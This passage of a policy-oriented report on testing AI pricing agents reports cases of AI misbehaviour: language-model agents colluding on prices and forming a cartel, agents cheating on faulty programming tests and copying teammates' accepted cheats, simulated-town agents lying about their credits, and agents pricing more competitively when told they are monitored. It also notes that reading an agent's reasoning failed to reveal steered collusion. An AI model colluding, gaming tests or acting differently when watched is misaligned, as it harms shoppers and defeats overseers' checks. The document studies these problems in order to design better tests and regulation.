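Searching for newcomers makes the problem worse. Suppose 49 alternatives are all as profitable as the current choice, profit varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5, and each alternative gets 20 runs. Each average will typically be off by about 1.1, and the alternative with the highest average will appear to earn about 2.5 more than it really does. The analyst should therefore retest any apparent winner with new runs before adding it to the table.

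*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) applied the method to pricing agents. Its 24 language-model candidates combined two models, three versions of the instructions and four kinds of earlier market record, including no record. The smaller model, GPT-5-nano, mostly went straight to the competitive price, so the researchers concentrated on six candidates that used GPT-5-mini. These competed in pairs for 50 periods, with four prices to choose from.

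A GPT-5-mini agent with no record of past play and no strategic advice usually priced competitively. An examiner who tested only that agent might have approved the model. But two other candidates, which had read records of play against rivals that cooperated but could not easily be exploited, formed equilibria. Their profits were close to the level of perfect collusion, both against copies of themselves and against each other. If rivals used a mixture of the two, an owner who switched to one of the other four candidates would lose 4.7 to 5.9 per 100 shoppers, about half the gain from perfect collusion. The margin of error was less than 1, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the result.

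The method can also make collusion look less likely. Luo and colleagues found that Q-learning agents with random starting values colluded fairly well with each other, but most trained agents could exploit them, so an owner would have little reason to choose them. When one seller's cost was $1 and the other's was $0.80, letting owners choose their agents removed most of the collusion. Calvano and colleagues found a collusion index of about 0.76 with a larger cost difference, but they gave both sellers the same algorithm and settings.

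This assumes that owners compare profits about as carefully as the analyst does, but many shops may use the agent that comes with their sales software. An examiner should therefore also test the configurations that are already popular, even if they do not form an equilibrium.

### Behaviour that spreads through a group

The payoff table assumes each configuration behaves in a fixed way. But agents can pick up habits from one another, and a test with two or three sellers may be too small to show this.

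In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was wrong, so that correct code failed it. The instructions told agents not to cheat and to report any task they could not complete. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier work. Among those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

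Rejecting cheats only partly discouraged later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. The choice of model mattered more. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Some of the difference between lone agents and teams came from their instructions rather than from the presence of teammates. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions that said code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, only 4 of 68 team members with an empty record cheated. An examiner comparing a group test with a single-agent test should therefore use the same instructions in both.

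Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest work of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents were always honest. When the honest ones stayed silent, the share of the remaining 191 agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, and it was still rising when the experiment ended. When the honest ones posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. On a second problem nobody cheated, so the spread of cheating also depends on the task.

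The planted cheater cannot have caused all of this directly, because it had only six neighbours and 11% of 191 is about 21 agents. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, which may explain many of the others.

A small test can easily miss behaviour that starts rarely and then spreads. In teams of 256 with an empty record, 2 of the 159 agents that Vaid observed, or about 1%, cheated without an example to copy. At a rate of 1%, at least one agent would start cheating in 3% of runs with a three-agent market and in 92% of runs with a 256-agent market. Planting a cheater, as Vaid did in most of the experiments, takes much less testing. It shows how far the behaviour spreads, but not how often it would start.

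The same thing may not happen in a market, because sellers compete and do not usually share a record of accepted work. But they can see each other's prices and offers. An examiner could add one seller that breaks a marketplace rule and profits from it, then watch whether the others start breaking it too.

### How long a test should last

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five simulated towns for 15 days, each with ten agents. The agents had jobs, memories and more than 120 tools, needed energy to survive, and could vote on new rules. Every town banned theft, violence and arson. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four.

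| Model | Agents alive after 15 days in its own town | Share of actions that broke these bans in its own town | Share in the mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0% | 0.04% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

In the mixed town, three of the ten agents survived. The fall in Grok's rate suggests that the presence of other agents can also improve an agent's behaviour, but only three agents in that town used Grok, and the figures come from one run of each town. The researchers say that repeated runs had similar overall outcomes but different numbers.

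The examiner's choice of what to measure also matters. The Claude town had the cleanest record on serious offences, with no thefts, assaults or arson, but it also had the most confirmed deception. At least 18 times, its agents told others that they had run out of credits when the records showed that they still had some.

A test lasting a few hours would have missed much of this. The Grok town lost all its agents within four days, and differences in rule-breaking between the towns became clear during the first week. Akkil and colleagues suggest that early measurements might predict how a group will end up. That would reduce the need for long tests, but five towns are too few to show that it works.

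For pricing agents, the usual 300 periods may cover only about three days of trading, because Amazon's automated pricing can update every 15 minutes (Luo et al.). At that rate, three months would take roughly 10,000 periods, and twenty runs of that length with three sellers would need 600,000 decisions. That is far too many to repeat for 22,100 markets, but it is feasible for the few that owners are likely to create.

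## Checking whether a simulated result holds in deployment

Even a long simulation with well-chosen competitors shows only what agents do in a simulated market. To check a price forecast of 1.80, someone would have to record it, let the same agents trade in a real market, and compare the resulting price with the forecast. Researchers have checked forecasts against real prices for mergers, but nobody seems to have done so for AI pricing agents. The evidence for these agents is less direct. It comes from field studies of older pricing software and a few small trials in which AI agents traded with real money.

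### Petrol stations in Germany

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where AI pricing software became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied its effect on margins. German stations must report every price change to a public authority, so the researchers had detailed prices for the whole country, but no list of the stations that used the software. In a 2021 version of the study, they looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how fast it reacted to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed within four weeks. About 30% of stations qualified, mostly in mid-2017.

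Stations that adopt software may differ from the rest in ways that also affect their margins, such as having better managers. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software to predict whether each of its stations would. A brand's headquarters can subsidise software for all its stations, but that decision should not depend on any one station's circumstances.

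Margins did not change significantly at adopting stations with no competitor in their postcode. In areas with two stations, margins stayed the same if one adopted and rose by about 38% if both did. Better demand forecasts can't easily explain this, because they should also help stations without competitors. Margins took about a year to start rising after both stations had adopted, which fits the long learning period in the simulations by Calvano and colleagues. By then, stations had become more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting their own price, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

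This is good evidence that pricing software can weaken competition outside a laboratory, and that it does so only when all the local competitors use it. It is much weaker evidence that a simulation can forecast prices, since the earlier simulations were not models of the German petrol market. Any similarity in the size of the effects is probably a coincidence, because the same conduct raises markups by different amounts in different markets. In the standard two-seller market, Riemer and colleagues' small model charged 1.669, a markup 41% above the competitive one and close to the German 38%. Sellers that gave their rivals' profits the same weight in the three-seller market would have markups 59% above the competitive level.

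The German figure is also uncertain. Clark and Ershov (2023), who co-wrote the study, describe a later version that used four signs of adoption instead of three and classified about 20% of stations as adopters. The average effect of adoption was 15%, compared with 9% in the 2021 version. They put the increase at almost 40% in markets where all two or three stations adopted, while *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review, gives 28% for two-station markets. One of the signs, a faster reaction to rivals, is also part of the behaviour that the researchers interpret as collusion, so a manager who started matching rivals' cuts by hand could look like an adopter.

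Clark and Ershov add that nobody knows which stations bought the same program. If one supplier's software used data from both stations in a town, the supplier could coordinate the stations' prices without either program learning to collude. A simulation of two independent agents would then be the wrong model, even if it predicted the right price.

Differences in how quickly sellers can change prices are another possible reason for high prices. Brown and MacKay's *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* examines allergy medicines at five large online retailers. Two could change their prices within an hour, one did so daily and two weekly. The daily retailer charged 10% more than the fastest one for the same products. A slow seller gains little from a price cut that a faster rival will match within the hour, so it may keep its price high even if no algorithm has learned to punish price cuts. However,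 if speed were the reason, there should be some effect when only one of two petrol stations adopts a pricing algorithm, and the German study found none.

In at least one case, a field study found the opposite effect to a simulation. In the simulation, Keppo and his co-authors found that hiding the rival's prices from one of two agents cut the price increase from 22% to 7%. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, studied a petrol market where competition weakened after one firm lost access to detailed data on its rivals' prices under an antitrust settlement. They explain that a firm that can't see its rivals' prices can't react to them quickly, which makes its own price a kind of commitment. Both results may be right for their own markets, but a regulator who relied on the simulation and took away one firm's data could have raised petrol prices.

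### Trials with real money and goods

Language models have a shorter record in real markets. Andon Labs, an AI testing company, built a simulation called Vending-Bench in which a language model runs a vending machine business. In 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, tested how the simulated research would carry over to a real shop. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office and lost money. It sold metal cubes at a loss and let staff talk it into discounts. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind.

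Later Claude models behaved very differently in simulation. When Claude Opus 4.6 competed with other models' vending machines, it formed a cartel to fix prices, as Futurism reported in 2026. The office shop used an older model, had no competing shop to collude with, and let customers haggle in a chat channel, so the contrast doesn't show that agents are ruthless in simulations and generous in real shops. A fair comparison would use the same model and instructions in both settings. So far the real shops have been more useful for improving the simulation than for confirming it. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a second version of the simulation that draws on real deployments and adds complications such as dishonest suppliers.

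Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) came closer to a proper comparison. In December 2025, 69 employees told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, and each received a $100 budget. Their agents negotiated for a week without consulting them. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once but honoured the deals in only one, and participants did not know which. The agents in that market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants handed over the goods.

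Two of the markets used only Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices, whereas small changes in wording changed prices a lot in the pricing experiments. Findings about instructions may not carry over between haggling once over a used bicycle and setting prices against the same rival for 300 periods.

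Project Deal cannot show whether real stakes change behaviour, because participants had no way to treat the real market differently or to step in when a negotiation went badly. Anthropic could test this with a small change to the design, by telling some agents that their deals were binding and others that their deals were practice, and comparing the prices.

The trial also showed that customer satisfaction is a poor check on a forecast, because an examiner who waited for complaints would have missed a clear difference in the prices the two models got. Participants rated the fairness of the models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale where 4 is fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results from Haiku.

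### Agents that take the market for a test

A simulated result may not hold in deployment if the agents treated the simulation as a test. When Riemer and colleagues told their small model that its behaviour would be monitored, the profit gain index fell from 0.442 to 0.278. With 20 runs per condition, the 95% confidence interval for the fall is about −0.06 to 0.39, so the warning may have had no effect. Telling the model that its thoughts would be monitored barely changed the index (0.439). In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, a similar warning reduced the price version of the index from 0.569 to 0.242 for DeepSeek-V3.1, but with only seven runs per condition.

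Together, the two results suggest that agents may price more competitively when they expect to be watched. If so, a simulation would understate collusion in deployment. Riemer and colleagues compare this danger to the case of Volkswagen's diesel cars, which reduced their emissions when they detected an official test.

An agent that believes its market is simulated may behave worse than it would in a real one, because nobody real would suffer. Radio Royal's *Claude Opus 4.6* reports that Andon Labs' researchers thought the model had probably worked out that its vending business was simulated. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* quotes a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, which considered whether collusion could get it reported and reasoned that "Price coordination via messaging is allowed in this sim". A simulation that produced this behaviour could overstate collusion in a real market, where price-fixing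 is illegal. However, Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that an Andon Labs co-founder doubts that models reliably separate simulated settings from real ones in a way that restrains them. If the co-founder is right, the simulation may not overstate collusion.

Examiners can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount, because they don't know the direction of the error. Reading the agents' reasoning may not help either. Riemer and his co-authors raised the small model's index from 0.013 to 0.781 by altering its internal numbers while it reasoned. When another copy of the model read the reasoning, its estimate of the probability of collusion stayed between 32% and 34%. Riemer and his co-authors suggest checking the internal numbers for signs that a model believes it is being tested, but a seller renting a model usually lacks the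 access this requires.

An easier check is to run the same market several times and vary only the clues about whether it is real. In some runs the product could have a realistic name and an irregular price history, and in others the instructions could mention an experiment. If prices barely change between runs, the agents' guesses about the setting probably matter little. If prices change a lot, the forecast should cover the whole range of results.

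### What changes once the agents arrive

People and firms respond to new agents, so deploying agents may change the market they were tested for. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, call the resulting difference in performance the "train-test-deploy gap". They expect it to arise as people change their habits, institutions change their rules and other algorithms adapt. They also argue that the harder a system exploits a pattern in past data, the more reason others have to break that pattern.

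The three-seller market shows how this could confuse a check on a forecast. Suppose the sellers' agents give their rivals' profits a weight of 0.42, as in the earlier forecast of 1.59, but shoppers start using comparison agents, which halves the differentiation parameter μ. The price is then 1.32, which is 27 cents below the examiner's forecast. The sellers' agents behave as they did in the test, and the price is still well above the new competitive level of 1.187, but the gap makes them appear to compete harder. Measuring demand again after this change would reveal the fall in μ that explains the gap.

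The office shop's customers adapted too. When staff tired of pressing Claude for discounts, they tried other tricks. One employee offered a contract for onions at a fixed future price, which US law forbids. Anthropic later let *Wall Street Journal* reporters run the shop because its own staff had lost interest in trying to break it. *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's account of the shop's second phase, concludes that simulations "only get you so far".

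The agents also change. During that second phase, Anthropic replaced the model twice, added tools and rewrote the instructions. Weeks with losses largely disappeared, but Anthropic made so many changes at once that nobody can tell how much each one helped.

An update can also change how willing a model is to collude. In Andon Labs' simulated competitions, Claude Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than earlier Claude models. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes five runs in which the newer Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose collusion. Opus 4.8 accepted such offers, but OpenAI's GPT 5.5 never accepted them. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which later faced different competitors, suggested a minimum price itself and soon sold below it. These competitions had few runs and different line-ups, so they do not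 prove a trend. Still, an examiner who had approved GPT 5.5 on the earlier result would have needed to test again after the update to GPT-5.6 Sol.

Frequent updates are a bigger problem when harm takes time to appear. In Germany, margins took about a year to start rising. A shop that replaced its language model every four months would have used three versions by then, and a forecast about the first would no longer apply.

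### Comparing what drives the results

*The reality gap* (2026), by the economic consultancy Oxera, proposes a way to check a simulation against a system that is already running. Oxera argues that a perfect copy of a large online marketplace would cost too much and take too long to build. Instead, an analyst can measure which factors best predict outcomes in the live system, do the same in the simulation, and compare the results.

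In Oxera's invented example, investigators suspect that a marketplace ranks its own products above those of other sellers. The marketplace's ownership of a product has an importance score of 0.35 as a predictor of ranking in the live system, but only 0.05 in the test version. The difference suggests that the test version leaves out whatever links ownership to ranking, so finding no bias there would be weak evidence that the live system is unbiased. Oxera recommends repeating the comparison for separate product categories and for combinations of factors, such as ownership together with a promotion.

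For pricing agents, the factors would include costs, the seller's previous price and its rival's previous price. An examiner would worry if the rival's price mattered a lot in the live market but hardly at all in the simulation, because agents can punish undercutting only if they respond to a rival's price.

A close match on one factor can still be misleading, as two versions of the GPT-4 pricing experiment show. Both used the instructions that warned against undermining profitability. The estimates below show how far an agent's price moves when one of the previous prices rises by 10 cents:

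| | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Response to the rival's previous price | 1.0 cent | 0.8 cents |
| Response to its own previous price | 4.8 cents | 9.2 cents |
| Eventual response if the rival's change is permanent | 2.0 cents | 9.5 cents |

The two systems' immediate responses to the rival are almost the same. But DeepSeek-V3.1 carries much more of each change over to the next period, so a lasting price cut by the rival would eventually lower DeepSeek-V3.1's price by nearly as much. The 9.5-cent figure is rough because a small error in either of the other two estimates would change it a lot. An examiner should therefore compare all the factors together and then check whether the two systems also reach similar prices.

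Importance scores, like the estimates in the table, can miss punishments that never occurred because no agent cut its price. They also don't show direction, because a rival's price could get the same score for an agent that matches it as for one that undercuts it.

A more basic limit is that the check needs live data, which doesn't exist before anyone uses the agents. An examiner could compare the simulation with the existing market, where people still set prices, but this would test the simulated shoppers and costs, not the agents. Oxera's method is therefore most useful in investigations of existing systems or after a limited release.

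### Designing a retrospective for AI agents

Researchers could build a record of forecasts and outcomes for AI agents, much as they have for mergers, and could plan it from the start. Examiners would record each forecast before the agents are released, along with the model version, the instructions, the data the agents see and the estimates of demand and cost. They should forecast the agents' conduct separately from prices, so that a change in shoppers' habits does not hide a correct prediction about the agents. They should also keep the forecast sealed until they have the results, because sellers or shoppers who read it might change their behaviour.

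Researchers would also need to know who uses which agent. Assad, Clark and colleagues note in *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets* (2022) that this information is rarely available. If researchers guess, their errors make effects look smaller. Suppose agents raise margins by 38%. If a fifth of the markets labelled as using agents don't use them, and a tenth of the other markets do, the measured difference is only about 27%. Clark and Ershov recommend a census of the pricing software that petrol stations use, and a register of AI agents could serve the same purpose.

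The next step is a staged release, in which some markets get the agents early and the rest serve as a control group while they wait. If a lottery decides the order, the early markets should not differ systematically from the others. The lottery has to choose whole markets, not individual sellers. If it had given the German software to one station in each two-station town, researchers would have found no effect and might have approved it for everyone. Online sellers often serve a whole country, so a marketplace might have to randomize by product category instead of by town, using categories distinct enough that shoppers rarely switch between them.

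The control group also has to wait long enough, since a three-month trial of the German software would probably have missed the rise in margins. The trial needs enough markets too. If the change in margins normally varies across markets with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, researchers would need about 63 markets in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an average rise of 10%.

Few sellers would agree to keep the same model for a year or more. Researchers could instead record every update, run the new version through the simulation and issue a new forecast before sellers switch to it. If sellers also introduced updates in stages, each update would provide another test. Researchers could then score the forecasts against a simple baseline, such as a prediction that margins will not change, and check separately whether the simulation ranked the agents correctly.

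Researchers could check whether the simulation also rejects harmless agents by trying some that did badly in the simulation in a few real markets, and withdrawing them if margins rose above an agreed limit. Withdrawing the agents would protect shoppers, but the researchers would not find out how high their prices would have gone.

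## Whether regulatory sandboxes and certification can do the job

A staged release needs someone with the power to enrol competing sellers together, delay the release in some markets and withdraw an agent that pushes up margins. Researchers have none of these powers, but regulators have some of them and already supervise trials of new products in regulatory sandboxes. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (Riemer et al.) goes further and proposes keeping AI agents out of market decisions until they have passed a test.

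### From application to exit

The EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox or take part in one. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), a draft of the detailed rules, sets out the procedure. A developer applies with a system that is not yet on the market or is about to change substantially. The authority has three months to answer, and considers how much regulators could learn, how new the system is and whether the developer faces a real legal difficulty. The two sides then agree on a sandbox plan with an end date, the objectives, the legal requirements at issue and, where necessary, safeguards.

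During the trial, the authority gives guidance, and it can suspend the trial if it finds a serious risk that nobody can reduce. Afterwards it writes an exit report, which the developer can use as evidence of compliance, but under the draft rules leaving a sandbox does not count as approval. Under the current text of the law, in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, developers who follow the plan and the guidance in good faith are protected from fines under the Act, but they must still compensate anyone the trial harms.

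Regulators and consultants use "sandbox" to mean either a supervised trial with real customers or a simulated test environment. Oxera reports that authorities increasingly ask for the simulated kind when they investigate a firm's algorithms. An AI Act sandbox can be either. According to *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a page by the German network regulator (Bundesnetzagentur), it may be physical, digital or a mixture, and tests in real conditions are optional.

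A pricing agent can be tested in a simulated market or in a trial with real shoppers. A simulated market can run for the equivalent of years, and no shopper pays too much if the agents collude. A trial with real shoppers needs no model of demand, but a regulator will want to keep it small and short. If the agent sets prices for only 2% of a shop's customers, its rivals have little reason to respond, and the examiner needs to see their responses.

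### What financial sandboxes have shown

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first financial sandbox in 2016. The sandbox lets firms try a new service on a limited number of customers, usually for up to about six months. According to the FCA's own 2017 review, it accepted 50 of 146 applications in the first two rounds, and 41 of those firms went on to test. About 90% of the firms that finished testing in the first round moved towards a wider launch.

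Other countries copied the idea quickly. The World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020) counted 73 financial sandboxes in 57 countries. In a 2019 survey by the World Bank and CGAP, a partnership that works on access to finance, regulators reported sandbox costs ranging from about $25,000 to more than $1 million. Marcelin (2026), in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, notes the World Bank's warning that paperwork and a shortage of resources could outweigh the benefits.

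The best evidence that sandboxes succeed concerns funding. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found in 2020 that firms raised about 15% more capital after they entered the UK sandbox, compared with firms that did not enter. A later version of their study also found that sandbox firms were more likely to survive. But investors may simply treat admission as a mark of quality. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) reports critics' worry that sandboxes make firms look legitimate without addressing risks to the wider system, and it calls the evidence on sandboxes' other goals thin.

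Consumer harm is among the outcomes researchers have measured least. Limiting the number of customers in a trial keeps harm small, as intended, but also makes the trial a poor guide to harm at full scale.

No published study seems to have measured how well a sandbox trial predicted a product's later behaviour. The OECD's *Regulatory Sandbox Toolkit* (2025) explains how to set up and run sandboxes but does not measure this. Suppose 3% of a new lender's customers default during its trial and 8% default after its launch. A study of funding would count this lender as a success if it raised money, even though the trial greatly understated the risk. To find such errors, a regulator would need retrospective studies like those done for mergers.

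### AI sandboxes in late 2026

EU member states originally had until August 2026 to open their AI sandboxes. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of 8 July 2026 moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. Marcelin cites a count from August 2025 in which only Spain had a working sandbox, five countries were building one, and 16 had not announced any plans. The Regulatory Review still reported only one working sandbox in May 2026.

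Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 and took in 12 systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. *Unlocking innovation AI regulatory sandboxes across the EU* also counts Denmark's as open, but it focuses on data protection, which may be why other counts leave it out. Walless' *Regulatory AI Sandbox in Lithuania* (2026) describes a Lithuanian scheme for small and medium-sized companies. Germany's network regulator, its federal data protection commissioner and the state of Hesse ran a simulated sandbox, which ended by March 2026 according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Trilateral pilot project for AI regulatory sandbox simulation successfully concluded* (2026).

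More sandboxes are likely. The July 2026 law lets the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises some AI systems directly, open a sandbox for those systems. *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), by the trade association ACT, notes that the law also makes more room for real-world tests outside sandboxes. In December 2026 the member states agreed on common principles for sandboxes in every field, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, describes the proposal behind these principles as non-binding but thinks it could help build a shared European approach to innovation.

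Nothing in the AI Act's articles on sandboxes forbids a joint test of competing agents, but nothing provides for one either. The closest provision is in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58*, which lets developers apply together with the firms that will use their system and with "other relevant third parties". An online marketplace, three of its sellers and the suppliers of their agents could perhaps apply as one group. Three difficulties would remain even then:

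- Under the draft rules, an agent that is already in use cannot enter unless it is about to change substantially, so the test could leave out the agents that newcomers will actually meet.
- The Act tells authorities to look for risks to fundamental rights, health and safety in particular. High prices would come in only if the sandbox also supervised competition law.
- Taking part is voluntary. The strictest rules apply to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, so the supplier of an ordinary shop's pricing agent has little legal uncertainty to resolve and not much reason to apply.

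The British, Singaporean and American schemes also deal mainly with one firm at a time. In 2025 the FCA started AI Live Testing, which helps individual financial firms test AI systems that are nearly ready for customers. The FCA also offers computing power and synthetic data to firms at an earlier stage. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot matched 17 organisations that used AI with 16 specialist testers in 2025. Each team examined one organisation's application, which is useful for finding faults in a chatbot but doesn't show how two companies' agents would interact.

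In the United States, the states have set up sandboxes ahead of the federal government. Utah has offered individual AI companies temporary relief from some rules since 2024. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 allows tests of up to three years, which would be long enough to see a rise in margins like the one at German petrol stations. IAPP's *Global AI Sandboxes* (2025) lists Delaware's scheme as approved and Oklahoma's as a proposal. Delaware's is the most relevant because it is specifically for AI agents, but it will not necessarily test competitors' agents together.

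### The rules for trading algorithms

EU financial law comes closer to requiring tests of interacting agents. Trading algorithms buy and sell shares and other investments with little human involvement, and they can react to one another within a fraction of a second. In August 2012, a faulty software update cost the US broker Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Knight had installed the new code on only seven of its eight servers, and the eighth ran old code that sent millions of unintended orders to the market.

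EU rules in force since January 2018 require a trading firm to test an algorithm before first using it and before every substantial update. The firm must check that the algorithm does nothing unintended, does not contribute to disorderly trading and keeps working when markets are under stress. It runs these tests away from its live systems, in its own test environment or in one that an exchange or a supplier provides. It must separately test that the algorithm communicates correctly with the exchange. When the firm starts using the algorithm live, it must set limits, for example on the size of orders and the number of exchanges it uses. Each year it must also check that its systems can handle twice the peak message traffic of the past six months.

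Exchanges must also give their members a way to test algorithms, either in a simulation that is as realistic as possible or with dummy securities on the exchange's own systems. Members must certify that they have tested their algorithms and explain how.

These rules only partly cover interaction. A firm has to consider what its algorithm might do to a market full of other algorithms, and an exchange's simulation can include disorderly conditions. But the rules do not require competitors to test their actual algorithms together before deployment. Each firm can test against recorded or invented trading and then certify its own algorithm. The tests also check for disorder, so they can miss collusion between sellers, which can produce very orderly prices.

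Still, an online marketplace could copy much of this. It could provide a test market, require every seller to use it before letting an agent set prices, and limit how far a new agent may move prices in its first weeks. Reid and colleagues call this arrangement federated governance, in which several organisations deploy agents in a shared environment under agreed rules. Petrol stations and independent web shops have no common host that could impose such a test, so a regulator would have to do it.

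A marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale also has a conflict of interest. In the three-seller market, if each agent gave the others' profits half as much weight as its own, fewer shoppers would buy, but total sales revenue and the marketplace's commission would both be 14% higher. An exchange has a clearer interest in preventing disorder than a marketplace has in preventing high prices.

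### Getting rivals into one test

A regulator could test the three sellers' agents together without requiring the sellers to reveal their instructions, cost data or software, which they will say are trade secrets. A pricing agent only has to take in market data and return a price, so each seller could connect its agent to the test through a sealed interface. A neutral operator, such as a university or a testing company, could run the market and give each seller only its own result.

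Sealed access makes cheating easier because a seller could connect a gentler agent to the test than the one it plans to deploy. To detect this, the operator could record a digital fingerprint of the agent's software and instructions, and an inspector could later compare it with that of the deployed version. If the seller rents its model, the model's developer would have to confirm which version was used. Sealed access also prevents the operator from checking a model's internal numbers for signs that it has detected the test, unless the developer cooperates.

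Joint testing can also raise problems under competition law. Rivals that tell one another how they plan to set prices may be breaking the law, and an agent's instructions can contain those plans. A neutral operator can keep each seller's instructions from the others, but an agent that learns or keeps notes would still have practised against its real competitors. Experiments by Luo and colleagues suggest that such experience can make an agent more collusive. The operator should therefore delete every copy of an agent that took part, along with its notes, and should not show any seller how prices moved.

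A competition authority that takes part in the sandbox could also reduce the sellers' legal risk. Under the AI Act, if the authority responsible for another law was actively involved in supervising the system and gave guidance on compliance, it cannot impose fines under that law. Customers could still sue for damages.

If the test uses simulated customers, its forecast depends on the demand model and is as sensitive as a merger simulation to the curvature of demand and the outside option. Privacy law adds to the difficulty because, as Oxera points out, firms may have to generate synthetic data to avoid exposing real customers. The operator can at least repeat the test under several demand models and see whether the agents' conduct changes.

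Using real customers solves that problem, but they might pay more during the trial. In the three-seller market, the earlier forecast for colluding agents was $1.59, which is 22 cents above the competitive price. With 1,000 sales a day, a year of such prices would cost shoppers about $80,000 extra. The sellers could set that much aside as compensation before the trial starts, but in a national market for groceries or fuel the amount would be too large.

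The cost of computing is a smaller obstacle. At one cent per pricing decision, the 20 three-month runs with three sellers in the earlier example would cost $6,000. Staff, legal advice and an estimate of demand would probably cost much more. Small firms can use the EU sandboxes for free, apart from exceptional costs, while authorities may charge larger firms in proportion to what the authorities spend.

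Updates are harder to deal with. If each of three sellers changes its agent every four months, the combination of agents changes nine times a year, or about every 40 days. With ten sellers, it changes about every 12 days. An EU authority may take three months just to decide whether to admit an applicant to a sandbox, and by then the three sellers' combination would have changed twice.

The regulator could require retesting only after a substantial update, as the trading rules do. But "substantial" is hard to define for language models, because changing a few words in the instructions can move prices a lot. It would be better to keep a fixed set of opponents and automatically run every new version against them, which could take hours instead of months. The regulator could then save the full joint test for versions that behave differently from their predecessors.

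### Certifying agents for markets

Certification would address the problem of voluntary participation by making a test a condition of entering the market. Riemer and his co-authors propose it because neither a firm's instructions nor an agent's written reasoning reliably shows whether the agent will collude. They would presume that a firm using such agents intends to collude unless the firm proves otherwise through the agents' behaviour. They set out four principles for a certificate but do not design a full one.

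The tests should stay off the public internet and change often, so that developers cannot train models to pass them. But secrecy makes it harder to tell a seller why it failed, and it prevents outsiders from checking the tests. An authority could publish old tests once it has replaced them.

Examiners should also judge an agent by its prices and profits. To pass, an agent must reach a low profit gain index by pricing sensibly near the competitive level. Otherwise the small model might pass when told to avoid collusion, since its erratic pricing kept profits low while shoppers paid more. Judging agents this way takes far more runs than most experiments have used. An examiner would need about 150 runs instead of 20 to cut the margin of error for the small model's index from about 0.14 to 0.05.

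An agent should be tested against varied opponents, including copies of itself and programs known to collude or to compete. This would catch combinations that a test with copies alone would miss, but it makes the pass mark harder to set. When a rival prices high, even an agent that cares only about today's profit does best to charge more than the competitive price, so an examiner who insisted on the competitive price would fail it for making the best response. The examiner would instead have to work out the best response to each opponent and measure how far the agent's price is from it.

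Finally, the certificate should apply to one fixed template for the instructions. Extra instructions, further training or changes to the model's internal numbers would cancel it, much as modifying a product can void its safety certificate. The evidence on wording supports this rule, but it would make certificates very narrow. A shop that sells 500 kinds of product in four countries might need separate approval for many of them. Riemer and his co-authors recognise the choice between a narrow certificate, such as one for a single product and region, and a broad one for a model in many uses.

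Researchers found some support for broad certificates in their own experiment. They identified the moments when a small model's choices moved the market towards collusion or competition, and compared the model's internal numbers between the two kinds of moment. Adjusting those numbers in the competitive direction lowered the average price to 1.494, just above the competitive level. The method also worked at other price scales, with three sellers, and in larger models from another family. But a seller with access to the model could remove or reverse the adjustment, and adjusting only some of the sellers' agents had less effect.

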